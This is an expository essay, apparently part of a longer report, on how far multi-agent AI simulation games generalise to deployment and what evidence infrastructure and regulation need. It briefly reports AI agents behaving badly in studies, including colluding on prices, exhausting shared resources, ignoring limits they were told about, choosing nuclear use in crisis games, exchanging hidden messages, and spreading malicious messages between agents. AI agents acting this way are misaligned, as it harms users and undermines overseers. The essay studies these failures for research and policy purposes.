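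Using the right subjects is a smaller advantage than it looks. Guala notes that it rarely settles whether a result applies outside the experiment, since the environment and the task are often the bigger worry. In 1986 the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin reproduced in the laboratory an alleged market failure in auctions for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Their result was convincing partly because professional executives did the bidding, but also because the experimenters had copied the auction rules and the uncertainty about what a lease was worth. Many agent games use the right subjects but don't reproduce the conditions those subjects would face in the real world.

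Two agents built on the same model can also behave differently if their prompts or tools differ. Reid and colleagues list ways a simple test can hide failures. A short list of actions conceals an agent's inability to pick the right tool, a short run ends before the agents have adapted to one another, and neat numerical feedback gives an agent no chance to misread a messy web page. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because a more complicated simulation can look realistic but be harder to match to any particular system.

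The advantage disappears when the models stand in for people. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language models tend to behave like an "average persona". In a number-choosing game, GPT-4 picked the popular answers 33, 50 and 66, as people did, but picked other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did reported less variation than among people. When variation is lower, Wu and colleagues recommend claiming only qualitative, group-level patterns. This sameness is an error in a crisis game about presidents, but it may be accurate in a simulation of a hundred booking agents that run on one model with similar instructions.

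Even when the agents match well, we still need to ask what the environment must contain for the result to carry over. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, treats this as the gap between "it works somewhere" and "it will work for us". A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, built around teaching mothers how to feed their children, coincided with a marked fall in malnutrition. World Bank evaluators credited it and other local programmes with at least half of the fall. Bangladesh copied the programme. After six years, carers in the programme areas knew more about feeding children, but malnutrition was as common there as elsewhere.

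Cartwright expresses the problem in a formula. In simplified form, an outcome Y depends on a cause X as

Y = a + bX + W,

where a is a starting level, W is the effect of other causes, and b is the strength of X's effect. The strength b is not a constant. It depends on support factors, the other conditions that X needs in order to work. A randomised experiment measures the average of b among its own participants, and that average carries over only if the target follows the same causal law and has a similar mix of support factors.

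Suppose that showing agents the same request counts raises the overload rate by 30 percentage points on servers without a queue and has no effect on servers with one. If no server in the game has a queue, the experimenters will correctly measure an effect of 30 points. But if 80% of real servers have queues, the average effect in deployment will be 6 points.

More games of the same kind would not have revealed this. Cartwright makes the same argument about schools in *Will Your Policy Work?*. A good trial in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved results, but when California cut class sizes, results generally did not improve. California needed about 18,400 more teachers, so it hired many poorly qualified ones, and it took rooms away from other useful activities. If a policy lacks one of its support factors, such as qualified teachers, it has no effect rather than a smaller one. Cartwright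 thinks the state needed a causal model of its own schools rather than further trials elsewhere.

The airline can make its own list of the conditions an overload might require: many agents want seats in the same minute, they react to the same signal, they can act at once, and the server has no queue. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 24%. The airline can check each condition on its own system without running another game.

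An organisation can also change its system to resemble the game. Some real auctions for mobile phone licences, for example, followed designs that economists had first tested at the California Institute of Technology. The sociologist Bruno Latour argued that scientific results hold outside the laboratory only where people recreate its conditions, as when Pasteur's anthrax vaccine worked on farms that repeated his laboratory's practices exactly. Guala considers this perhaps the safest way to apply a laboratory result, but not the only one. An airline that accepted one SEND or WAIT per agent per minute would have far less to extrapolate, but it would also copy the game's defects.

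### Multiplying by a safety factor

In their report for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor as a shortcut for estimating a system's failure rate in deployment from its failure rate in simulation. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and larger for a complicated one. They intend it for simulations of a specific real system, but a reader of a risk report could easily apply it to a headline figure from a toy game.

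Doubling a high rate can give a probability above 100%, as it did for the booking game and would for the small models' 53.8%. Doubling the odds instead avoids this and gives 70% for the small models. Multiplying also fails when the simulation produced no failures, because the result is zero whatever the factor. After 200 independent runs without a failure, the simulation's underlying failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), and a cautious analyst would start from that figure. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately stressing the system rather than repeating ordinary runs.

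It is harder to tell whether the factor should be above or below 1. Reid and colleagues describe tests too simple to expose an agent's weaknesses. If that is the main problem, simulations understate failure and the factor should be above 1. But the booking game also leaves out quiet minutes. If demand is high enough in only one minute out of 500, as assumed earlier, the right factor is 1/500, before any allowance for queues. The pricing research also suggests a factor below 1. The largest rise in petrol margins was less than half the simulated rise, which implies a factor of about 0.4 if the two markets are comparable at all.

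A range for each part of the problem is more informative than a single factor. Suppose the airline expects ten agents to compete in between one minute in 5,000 and one minute in 50, and expects overloads in 10 to 90% of those minutes. The server would then be overloaded in between 0.002% and 1.8% of all minutes. This range is wide mainly because the estimates of competition differ by a factor of 100, while the estimates of overload differ by a factor of 9. The airline would therefore learn more by counting the minutes in which ten agents compete than by refining the game.

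Safety factors come from engineering. A bridge designer deliberately overstates the load because a bridge that is too strong costs less than one that collapses. An airline might reasonably double an overload estimate when deciding how much spare capacity to buy, but the same doubling would bias a forecast. If the airline were choosing between AI agents and human booking staff and doubled only the agents' failure rate, it could pick the worse option.

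### Whether a game can be more than a possibility proof

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) gives the most developed defence of learning from invented worlds. One of its examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run with coins on a board of 64 squares. Each coin moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even when one-third is enough for a coin to stay, the board usually ends up sharply divided. Schelling wanted readers to conclude something about American cities, but no such conclusion can be deduced from the model.

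Sugden argues that we get from a model to the world by ordinary induction. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia will expect it in Cleveland, and a model city can serve as one more case if it is credible, meaning that its assumptions fit together and fit what people know about real causes. Agent games are credible in one respect, since their players may be real. Mori and Johnson's payoff rule does badly by this standard because it makes an agent that waits lose something whenever the server works, which does not normally happen to a booking agent.

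Sugden also separates explaining from predicting. The cities Schelling modelled were already segregated, so his model offered a possible cause for a visible pattern. The pricing simulations similarly offer a possible cause for a pattern already seen in the German petrol data. Nobody has yet seen booking agents overload an airline's server, so a forecaster has to infer both that the cause will operate and that the effect will follow.

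The strongest case against letting a game result change a forecast is in Cartwright's *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?* (2009). She argues that economics has few general principles, so its models need many unrealistic structural assumptions to reach any interesting conclusion. Because the conclusion plainly depends on those assumptions, applying it to a real situation "seems a bad bet". Agent games provide plenty of evidence for her argument. Mori and Johnson's payoff rule raised the equilibrium overload rate, and adding a king to Borah's commons game made GPT-5 fail every time.

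Sugden later rejected one of Cartwright's examples. Schelling's result does become sensitive to the city's layout if people always prefer more integration, but that change replaces the model's central assumption about preferences. One could similarly defend the commons game by arguing that adding a king makes it a different game. This defence preserves the original result, but the forecaster must then establish which of the two games the deployment resembles.

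Guala and Mittone (2005), in *Experiments in economics*, suggest a more modest role that suits most agent games. They observe that many experiments have no specific real-world target and instead add to a "library" of robust phenomena that people can consult case by case. Martin Jones, in *External validity and libraries of phenomena*, considers Guala's wider views unjustified and potentially damaging to experimental economics. According to Guala (2014), in *The Role of Experiments in Economics*, one point in dispute is whether a laboratory can test claims about external validity at all. The boundary between a laboratory and its target is less clear for AI agents than for people, because a laboratory that ran the real agents in a sealed copy of the airline's software would contain much of its target.

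Cartwright's objection is close to decisive against using a game to estimate how often a behavior will occur in deployment. It is weaker against a claim about what causes the behavior when researchers changed one input, the deployed model responded, and the airline has confirmed that its own system contains the necessary conditions. The objection also applies to the alternatives. An airline that ignores the game will still rely on some assumption about how agents behave, perhaps that they will respect a limit once someone tells them about it. In the games, that assumption was wrong for several models.

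For a single published failure in a game with no link to a particular system, a ratio between 1 and 1.5 seems generous enough. For a mechanism that has survived varied designs, in the model that will be deployed and with its support factors confirmed, 3 to 5 would be defensible. That would raise a 20% forecast to between 43% and 56%. These ratios are judgements, and nobody can calibrate them until researchers have compared many game results with the same agents' later behaviour. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* reaches a similar conclusion about experiments with people, that strong claims about whether laboratory results hold in the field must wait for more field experiments.

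## Tests a simulation should pass before it is relied on

A likelihood ratio of 3 to 5 is defensible only if somebody has checked how the experimenters built the game, whether its result holds when the game is changed slightly, and how closely the game resembles the real system. In 2025, Reid and colleagues wrote that there were no established standards for governing groups of language-model agents. Fields that have used simulations for longer do have standards, and parts of those standards apply to agent games.

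### Describing what the program does

Ecologists often simulate many individual animals that follow rules and affect one another. Early descriptions of these agent-based models left out so much that other researchers could not rebuild them. Many ecologists now describe their models in a format called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*.

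An ODD description has seven parts in a fixed order and typically fills five to ten pages. The parts cover the model's purpose, the agents and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting state, any outside data, and the details of every process. Modellers tend to describe the story they have in mind, so Grimm and colleagues offer the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

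For the booking game, the description would include the exact prompt, the number of past minutes it contains, and the payoff for waiting, and would state that all the agents choose at once. The design concepts are more revealing, because modellers must separate the behaviour they impose through rules from the behaviour that arises from the agents' decisions. Hammond and colleagues would have had to list their drivers' opposed conventions as imposed, and readers could have seen that most of the clashes probably resulted from the set-up.

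The first part also names the real-world patterns the modellers will use to judge whether the model is realistic enough. Grimm and Ayllón (2020), in *Supplementary file S1*, provide a sentence for authors to complete. If an airline's logs showed that requests tend to bunch together just after quiet minutes, the makers of the booking game might enter that pattern. A team that can't complete the sentence has not yet connected its game to any real system.

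An ODD description is supposed to let readers rebuild each process, but nobody can rebuild a commercial language model from a description. Experimenters should therefore also report the exact model version and sampling settings, and preferably the transcripts. An ODD description would also not have revealed the differences between runs that may explain the gap Mori and Johnson reported between large and small models. Grimm and colleagues call for a separate standard for describing simulation experiments, and that standard could cover such differences.

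### Matching the checks to the decision

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of blood flowing through a heart pump. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, a model's credibility should match how much people rely on it as evidence. Users first state the question the model will help to answer. They then assess how much the model will influence the decision and how bad the consequences would be if it were wrong. Under *Stage 3*, guidance from CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, these two factors together determine how much checking the model needs.

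The same experiment might be good enough for one decision and nowhere near good enough for another. An airline might use the booking game to help decide whether to buy some spare capacity for the agents' first month. It also has years of traffic logs to inform that decision, and if the game is wrong, it wastes a little money. But the airline might also remove the queue from its server because a newer model produced no overloads in the game. Here the game is the main evidence, and an error could leave travellers without tickets.

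A team that can't meet the higher requirement can narrow the question instead, for example by using the game to design a stress test rather than to forecast overloads. Grading decisions carries over to agent games better than the engineering tests do, because V&V 40 is for physics-based models and there are no equations for the behaviour of language models that are as trusted as those of physics.

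The UK government's Aqua Book, a guide to producing analysis for official decisions, also says that checks should be in proportion to the stakes. It gives separate roles to the people who commission an analysis, carry it out, and assure its quality. Under this division, someone other than the experimenters would need to check any experiments run for a risk report.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses standard terms to describe how certain its conclusions are. It rates evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, and uses both ratings to set a level of confidence. It also defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. By this standard, the GovSim result is limited evidence about AI agents in general, however many reports repeat it. An author could express high confidence that some models, acting in groups,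 can exhaust a shared resource, without giving any probability that deployed agents will do so.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI applies similar ideas to AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. The law's rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

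The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a standard for model evaluations called "high scientific and technical rigour". It has three components:

- Internal validity: results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them.
- External validity: results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".
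- Reproducibility: others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had earlier proposed the same three requirements for the EU, along with a fourth, portability, which the glossary does not define.

The examples under internal validity would catch many of the faults in agent games. They include large enough samples, control of confounding variables, reruns with individual parts changed, and detailed inspection of what the model did. Mori and Johnson's comparison of large and small models would fail the check for confounding variables. Inspecting the transcripts could also reveal agents that had lost track of the game, as Pham and colleagues' rule-tracking questions did.

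The examples under external validity are weaker. A company may show external validity by documenting the test environment, including how diverse it is and how it differs from the real world. A team could write that its game has no queue. That would help readers, but it would not show that the result holds for servers with queues.

The Code's Appendix 3.2 helps close this gap. As paraphrased in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires companies to draw out a model's abilities in a way that matches its expected use, for example by adapting its tools and prompts. A test that limits a booking agent to answering SEND or WAIT probably wouldn't meet this requirement if the company expects customers to give the agent a web browser.

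The Code applies to companies that sign it, so a university laboratory can ignore it. A signatory could still use the laboratory's game as "model-independent information", meaning research that isn't tied to one model but may inform the assessment of several. The Code's glossary does not apply the standard of rigour to that category, so a published game could enter a company's risk assessment with less scrutiny than the company's own tests.

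### Simulated people and simulated agents

Most proposals for validating language-model simulations concern models that play people. Wu and colleagues suggest judging how much variety a simulation needs by asking whether the research question could still be answered if every agent behaved like the average one. For the booking game, it could not, because overloads also depend on whether the agents tend to make requests in the same minutes.

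The experimenters must compare this variety with human data when models stand in for people, but with the mix of models, prompts and users that the airline expects when booking agents represent themselves.

Other recommendations by Wu and colleagues also apply here unchanged. Researchers should vary the wording of prompts, the descriptions of personas, the starting conditions, and model settings such as the randomness of replies. Of the 21 studies Wu and colleagues reviewed, 20 did at least some of this, but nine of those did so only partially, in some cases varying a single factor. In long runs, researchers should also check that each agent keeps its assigned character, because gradual drift could be mistaken for a change in the group.

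Wu and colleagues also recommend a "contradiction audit", a search for studies that disagree. They describe one paper in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave frequent defection in the prisoner's dilemma, another in which models never forgave even a single defection, and the GovSim study, in which most models overused a shared resource. Citing only one of these studies could make language models look generous, vindictive or greedy.

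Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) propose three preconditions in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. Two are mainly about people. Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, and nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Software agents have no history of discrimination or right to be consulted. But part of the argument for participation is that people can spot false assumptions about their own lives, and a server engineer could spot false assumptions in the booking game.

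The third precondition, accountability, applies fully to agent games. Luo and colleagues want a record of who commissioned a simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by a decision should be able to contest it. Developers should also publish reports on how they built and validated the simulation, who should interpret it, and where it succeeded or failed in use.

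Luo and colleagues point out that officials can't observe what would have happened under a policy they didn't adopt, so forecasts of human behaviour are hard to check. Researchers who study AI agents can compare both cases by running the same agents in a sealed copy of the server with and without a proposed rule.

### A simulation that officials used

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. The first simulation had 100 agents who spread rumours online during a lockdown. The team cared about the subject but doubted the simulation, because they had no access to the private chats they needed to check it against. The project then switched to simulating an evacuation of the university's graduation ceremony, an annual event that anyone can watch.

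After the officials criticised a version with 500 agents, Li and colleagues built one with 3,000 students, realistic aisles and bottlenecks, and volunteers who directed the crowd. The researchers then attended the real ceremony in May 2025. The simulation had included no families, but more than half of the people at the ceremony were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them.

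The next version had almost 13,000 agents, including families, and the officials judged that its ordinary crowd movements matched their experience. They then used it to simulate emergencies. Opening an extra exit cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The officials changed their volunteer training and emergency procedures, and sent the proposed exit for a feasibility review.

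Comparing the simulation with a routine event exposed an omission that better prompts might never have revealed. An airline could run the same test by checking whether its simulation reproduces an ordinary day's traffic. But a match with a calm crowd is little evidence of how people would move during a bomb threat. Li and colleagues explain how the officials came to trust the emergency results, but that explanation doesn't establish that the results were reliable.

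The order of events is also a little worrying. The officials used recordings of the version without families to train volunteers before the May ceremony, and the check that found the largest error came after that training. This may have done no harm, since the recordings showed real bottlenecks.

### Predicting games the agents were not built for

A simulation can match known results because its makers adjusted it until it did. Wu and colleagues add that a language model's training data may have included those results. Having the simulation predict results that don't exist yet avoids both problems.

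*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) tested this with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20, so the best request depends on how far ahead the other player thinks. Manning and Horton wrote prompts for GPT-4o that described different depths of strategic reasoning, and adjusted the mix until the agents' choices resembled those of fewer than 200 people.

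Other prompts had no basis in theory, such as those using historical figures, personality types or instructions to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others. For example, an agent that always picks 17 cannot predict choices in a game whose numbers run from 1 to 10. The agents with strategic prompts passed the test on two variants of the original game, then predicted people's choices in four new games with at least 53% less error than GPT-4o without special prompts.

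For the main test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus, the rule for earning it and other features. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people, about three per game. The agents had been created months earlier, and the researchers registered their predictions before the people played.

On average, the strategic agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as unprompted GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.38 against equilibrium play, 1.48 against a standard psychological model of strategic reasoning (a comparison the researchers added after registering their plan), and 1.22 against a blind guess that treats every number as equally likely. Dividing 1.54 by 1.22 gives about 1.26, so the blind guess predicted people better than unprompted GPT-4o did, which is a strong reason to test a model before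 using it to stand in for people.

The test supports claims about this family of two-player number games, and not about fisheries or nuclear crises. It also concerns predictions of people. The design carries over to AI agents, though, and it shows how researchers should spend a limited number of runs. If they draw n settings at random and run each m times, the variance of the average result is

(variance between settings + average variance within a setting ÷ m) ÷ n.

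Suppose booking agents fail in half of all runs on average, and the failure rate varies between settings with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the estimated average is about 0.9 points if 4,500 runs are spread over 1,500 settings, but about 11 points if they are spread over only five. Most agent games resemble the second design, with many rounds in a few settings.

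Even if a simulation predicts behaviour well across new games, its predictions still need to be tested in deployment. Reid and colleagues' staged testing does this by ending with a pilot and monitored deployment. The team should use each stage to confirm what it learned in the previous one, and if the results differ, it should stop until it has found the reason. A pilot can also mislead, because the extra human supervision may hide failures that appear once the supervisors leave. The approach also assumes that one organisation controls all the agents, but an airline, for example, does not control its customers' agents.

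### One study and eight checks

Suppose a team reports that ten booking agents sharing a server with six places overloaded it in 70% of minutes. When the server gave each agent its own random number to guide its choice, the figure fell to 40%, close to the 38% expected if each agent independently sent a request with probability 0.6. The paper's abstract concludes that AI agents will overwhelm airline servers unless airlines give them such numbers. An airline is considering whether to do so.

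| Check | Source | The invented study |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the decision it should inform | ASME, CMAC | Fails: the abstract predicts deployment, while the airline needs to know whether the numbers help |
| Describe the program and its differences from the real system | Grimm and colleagues, European Commission | Partly: the code and prompts are public, but the paper doesn't mention queues |
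| Set up the agents as users will | Reid and colleagues, Future of Life Institute | Fails: the agents cannot resend a request |
| Vary the wording and conditions | Wu and colleagues, European Commission | Passes on direction: six wordings gave overload rates from 45% to 85%, and the numbers reduced all of them |
| Predict results in new settings | Manning and Horton | Passes: the team predicted an improvement in at least 80 of 100 random settings and found one in 91 |
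| Compare with routine operation | Li and colleagues | Fails: the team had no server logs |
| Get an independent check | Luo and colleagues, the Aqua Book | Fails: a company that sells the random-number software paid for the study and checked it |
| Look for studies that disagree | Wu and colleagues | Passes: the team found two and explained the differences |

The number of tests a simulation passes is not a useful score, because each failure affects different claims. Without server logs, the 70% can't support a forecast, but the evidence that the numbers reduce crowding in the game hardly depends on logs. For the airline, it matters more that the game leaves out retries, because the benefit might disappear if an agent whose number means it should wait can try again a second later.

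The team could add retries and rerun the game in an afternoon, and a laboratory with no stake in the software could repeat the work. If the result held, the airline would have a good reason to try the numbers in a pilot, though it still wouldn't know how often its server would overload without them.

### Early warnings

Strict standards can delay warnings. A small team that sees something alarming in a game may have no server logs, no outside checker and no money to test 1,500 settings. If journals and risk reports left out everything that failed the eight checks, their readers would learn of some dangers only after an incident. The agents that OpenAI found exchanging messages in June 2026 were worth investigating at once, even though the case would have failed most of these checks as a study.

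The tests a simulation must pass can depend on how its result will be used, as they do under V&V 40. A warning that a failure is possible needs only a full description of the simulation and a successful rerun, which most teams can manage. The later tests become necessary when someone wants to base a high-stakes decision on the result.

The EU's Code already provides for reporting incidents to the authorities before their cause is proved. If a signatory reasonably suspects that its model caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, it should normally send a first report within two days. The root-cause analysis can come later, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

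This solution works only if later readers remember how little the first warning claimed. Luo and colleagues worry that an imperfect simulation may become a baseline for later decisions once it is in the policy record. The GovSim survival rate shows how easily reports can drop a figure's limits when they repeat it. Report writers can reduce this risk by putting the limit in the same sentence as the number, so that a hurried reader has to copy both.

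Reassuring results should face the same checks. Reid and colleagues ask what happens if a test misses the critical failures and an organisation uses it to justify deployment. A false alarm about the booking agents might leave the airline with an unnecessary queue, while false reassurance could lead it to remove one it needs.

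## How much evidence infrastructure rules and regulation need

The booking game raised the airline's forecast of weekly overloads from 20% to 24%, and the airline must decide whether to spend money to prevent them. That decision also depends on how much the overloads would cost, how much a remedy would cost, and how well the remedy would work.

Governments face a larger version of this problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the evidence dilemma. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Officials may entrench measures that do nothing or cause harm if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Much of the evidence about risks from future abilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory, and agent games belong in that group.

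The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because some early actions need far less evidence than others. A server operator can add a queue on much weaker evidence than a legislature would need to ban AI agents from a market.

### When a measure is worth its cost

A measure is worth taking when

probability of the loss × size of the loss × share of the loss averted > cost of the measure.

Suppose the overloads would cost the airline 100 units, and a remedy would prevent 30% of that loss. If the remedy costs 5 units, it is worth buying when the probability of the overloads exceeds 5 ÷ 30, or about 17%. If it costs 10, the threshold is about 33%.

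The airline should buy the cheaper remedy and refuse the more expensive one at both 20% and 24%. The game result changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those figures, which here means the remedy costs between 6 and 7.2. Even then, an airline that buys a remedy for 7 because of the game gains only 0.2 on average.

Running the game may still have been a good idea, because on the airline's earlier estimates it had a 26% chance of producing no overloads. That result would have lowered the forecast to about 8%, and the airline would have saved the 5 that the cheaper remedy costs. Buying that remedy without running the game gains 1 on average. Running the game first raises this to about 1.7, entirely because of the chance of a clean result. For the remedy that costs 10, the game is worthless, because neither result would lift the forecast above 33%. A team can do this calculation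 before it runs an experiment, and if no result could change the decision, it should run a different experiment.

The share averted is uncertain too. If the airline thinks there is only a 50% chance that the cheaper remedy works, it should expect to avert 15% of the loss, and the threshold rises from 17% to 33%. A trial that raised its confidence in the remedy to 90% would lower the threshold to about 19%, just below the original forecast, so the airline would buy the remedy. Another demonstration of overloading like the first would not have changed its decision, so the trial is the more valuable experiment here. It is also the kind of test that any claim about an intervention needs.

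Being able to withdraw a measure matters at least as much as its price. In this example, the problem, if real, causes a loss of 20 a year for five years. The remedy costs 2 a year and prevents 6 of that annual loss on average. The problem is real with probability p, and one year of operation will show whether it is. An airline that waits a year and then buys the remedy only if the problem is real gains 16p on average. If it buys now and can cancel after a year, it gains 20p − 2(1 − p), which beats waiting when p is above 33%. If a contract or law commits it to all five years, it gains 30p − 10, which beats waiting only when p is above 71%.

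A measure that produces its own evidence has a much lower threshold. Suppose the airline could find out how often agents compete for seats only by installing a queue that recorded every time it filled up. The airline would then learn nothing by waiting, so the queue would be worth installing at any probability above 9%.

### Proposals for infrastructure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists many technical measures to consider. It defines agent infrastructure as systems and shared protocols, outside the agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. In road safety, traffic lights would be infrastructure, while driver training would correspond to changing the agent.

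One proposal is an agent identifier, a unique label for each running copy of an agent that could include information such as who is responsible for it. If a booking agent split its work among ten helpers, linked identifiers would let the airline see that all ten were acting for one customer. Interaction protocols would give agents a common way to send messages and make agreements, perhaps about which of them should wait. Rollbacks would let someone undo an agent's action, such as a mistaken booking.

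Chan and colleagues support these ideas with analogies, such as number plates on cars, and past cases, such as secure web connections making online shopping possible. They also cite other people's prototypes, such as one research group's software that returns a system to an earlier saved state. They report no experiments on whether any of the measures reduces failures among agents, and they present the measures as research directions, each with limitations and open questions.

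Chan and colleagues also warn that this infrastructure could fail or cause harm. They propose certifying agents' properties, but note that TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. One study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, because somebody else would have to clean up. Devices that help agents keep promises to each other could also help them cooperate against everyone else, a risk for which Chan and colleagues cite the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues.

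The missing experiments hardly matter for some of these measures. An airline that wants to block one misbehaving agent has to be able to tell it apart from the others, regardless of the results of any game. But if the airline wants identifiers in order to reduce overloads, it is relying on an untested intervention claim. Rollbacks would not help with overloads, because they cannot restore the time travellers lost while the server was down.

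Adoption also affects how easy a measure is to test. Chan and colleagues point out that rollbacks, and tools that let a person review an agent's actions, help even if few firms use them. One airline could try them for a month and compare the results. Identifiers and communication protocols work only if other parties recognise them, so a trial by a single firm would provide little evidence of their value.

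Widespread adoption creates the opposite problem, because a shared standard is hard to abandon. The Border Gateway Protocol, which helps route internet traffic, lets any network claim to have a route to any other, and nobody can verify the claim. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that allows verification. An engineer can remove a queue from one server, but adopting a common protocol for millions of agents would be closer to making the five-year commitment with its 71% threshold.

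Waiting has a drawback here too. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own channels into online services, separate from human traffic, so that an operator could cut off agents in an emergency without blocking people. In 2025 agents still struggled with websites built for humans, so an easier channel would have attracted them. That attraction weakens as agents get better at using ordinary websites.

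### Proposals for regulation

Mandatory multi-agent testing would require firms to test agents together before releasing them. Casper and Mindermann (2026) set out a voluntary version in the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They say firms that deploy agents should test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation.

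The games provide enough evidence to require a group test, because the requirement rests on the claim that tests of individual agents can miss a failure. The ambulance and lake experiments both showed this, and a group test is a modest thing to ask for.

A pass mark would need much better evidence. If a regulator licensed only booking agents that overloaded a simulated server in fewer than 10% of rounds, it would be treating a game's failure rate as a forecast of real-world failures. Developers might also train their agents to do well in that game. Requiring firms to run and publish tests avoids the first problem and reduces the second, although a clean result can still reassure people more than it should.

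Casper and Mindermann write that standards bodies and security agencies in several countries are coming to see interactions between agents as a major source of risk. A Chinese standards committee, for example, lists deadlock and resource overload among the threats. But much of the support they cite consists of lists of threats and companies' accounts of their own safeguards. One exception is a set of tests in which Microsoft found problems that arise only in networks of agents, such as malicious messages that spread from one agent to the next. Casper and Mindermann also cite the report by Hammond and colleagues, but its games are not new evidence.

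Diversity requirements would limit how many agents in one market could run on the same model. The evidence for this remedy is poor, although the idea is plausible because copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time. Lee's mixed markets were on average no less collusive than uniform ones, and in the lake game a mixed group did worse than a uniform one. The Tokyo experiments support giving each agent a different number, which takes little effort, rather than making firms buy from different vendors.

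A remedy that might backfire needs a high probability of loss to justify it. Suppose a diversity rule has a 50% chance of averting 30% of the loss, a 20% chance of adding 20% to it, and otherwise does nothing. On average, it averts 11% of the loss. If the rule costs 10 and the loss would be 100, the regulator would have to be about 91% sure that the loss was coming to justify the rule.

Limits on deployment range from a cap on the number of agents in one system to a ban on agents in a whole market. A ban gives up whatever good the agents would have done, which is usually a lot, so a regulator needs to know roughly how often they would fail. Games can't provide that rate. Milder limits need less evidence. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, in which an operator first slows an agent down, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down for good only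 in critical cases. The Flash Crash supports automatic halts in particular, because a five-second pause helped to end it.

When the possible loss is enormous and a rule would impose little burden, the decision may not need evidence from a game. A rule that costs 5 and averts 30% of a loss of one million is worth having if the probability of that loss exceeds one in 60,000. A ban on letting language models launch nuclear weapons would impose almost no burden because nobody proposes to let them. The case for the ban would be just as strong if Payne's tournament had ended with nuclear use in two games instead of 20. But people can abuse this arithmetic to justify a burdensome rule by imagining a large enough disaster, and no game can show whether the probability of that disaster is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

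The table sorts the measures by cost, by how easy they are to withdraw, and by the claim they mainly rest on. The entries for cost and ease of withdrawal are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cost | Withdrawal | Main claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue on one server | Low | Easy | Possibility | Enough to act |
| Reports of incidents and near misses | Low | Easy | Possibility | Enough to act |
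| Different random numbers for each agent | Low | Easy | Intervention | Good in some games, none from deployment |
| Rollbacks | Moderate | Fairly easy | Intervention | Prototypes and existing uses, such as reversed bank payments |
| Mandatory multi-agent tests | Moderate | Fairly easy | Possibility | Enough to require tests, not to set a pass mark |
| Agent identifiers | Moderate, with a loss of privacy | Hard once services depend on them | Intervention | Analogies |
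| Shared communication protocol | Moderate | Hard | Intervention | Mixed: talking helped in the lake game, but also helped agents attack Hugging Face |
| Diversity requirement | High | Hard | Mechanism and intervention | Mixed |
| Ban from a market | Usually high | Varies | Rate | Almost none from games |

Research on groups of agents is another measure that costs money. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical safety research. They recommend projects costing under $10 million over two years, including multi-agent testbeds, which are shared environments for experiments. They define severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. If $10 million of research would reduce a $10 billion loss by 1%, or $100 million, it would be worth funding whenever the probability of that loss was above 10%. The 1% is a guess, and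 the survey is small. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and between three and nine of them rated each of the top five areas. Weak evidence matters less here, though, because a mistaken grant does little lasting damage.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

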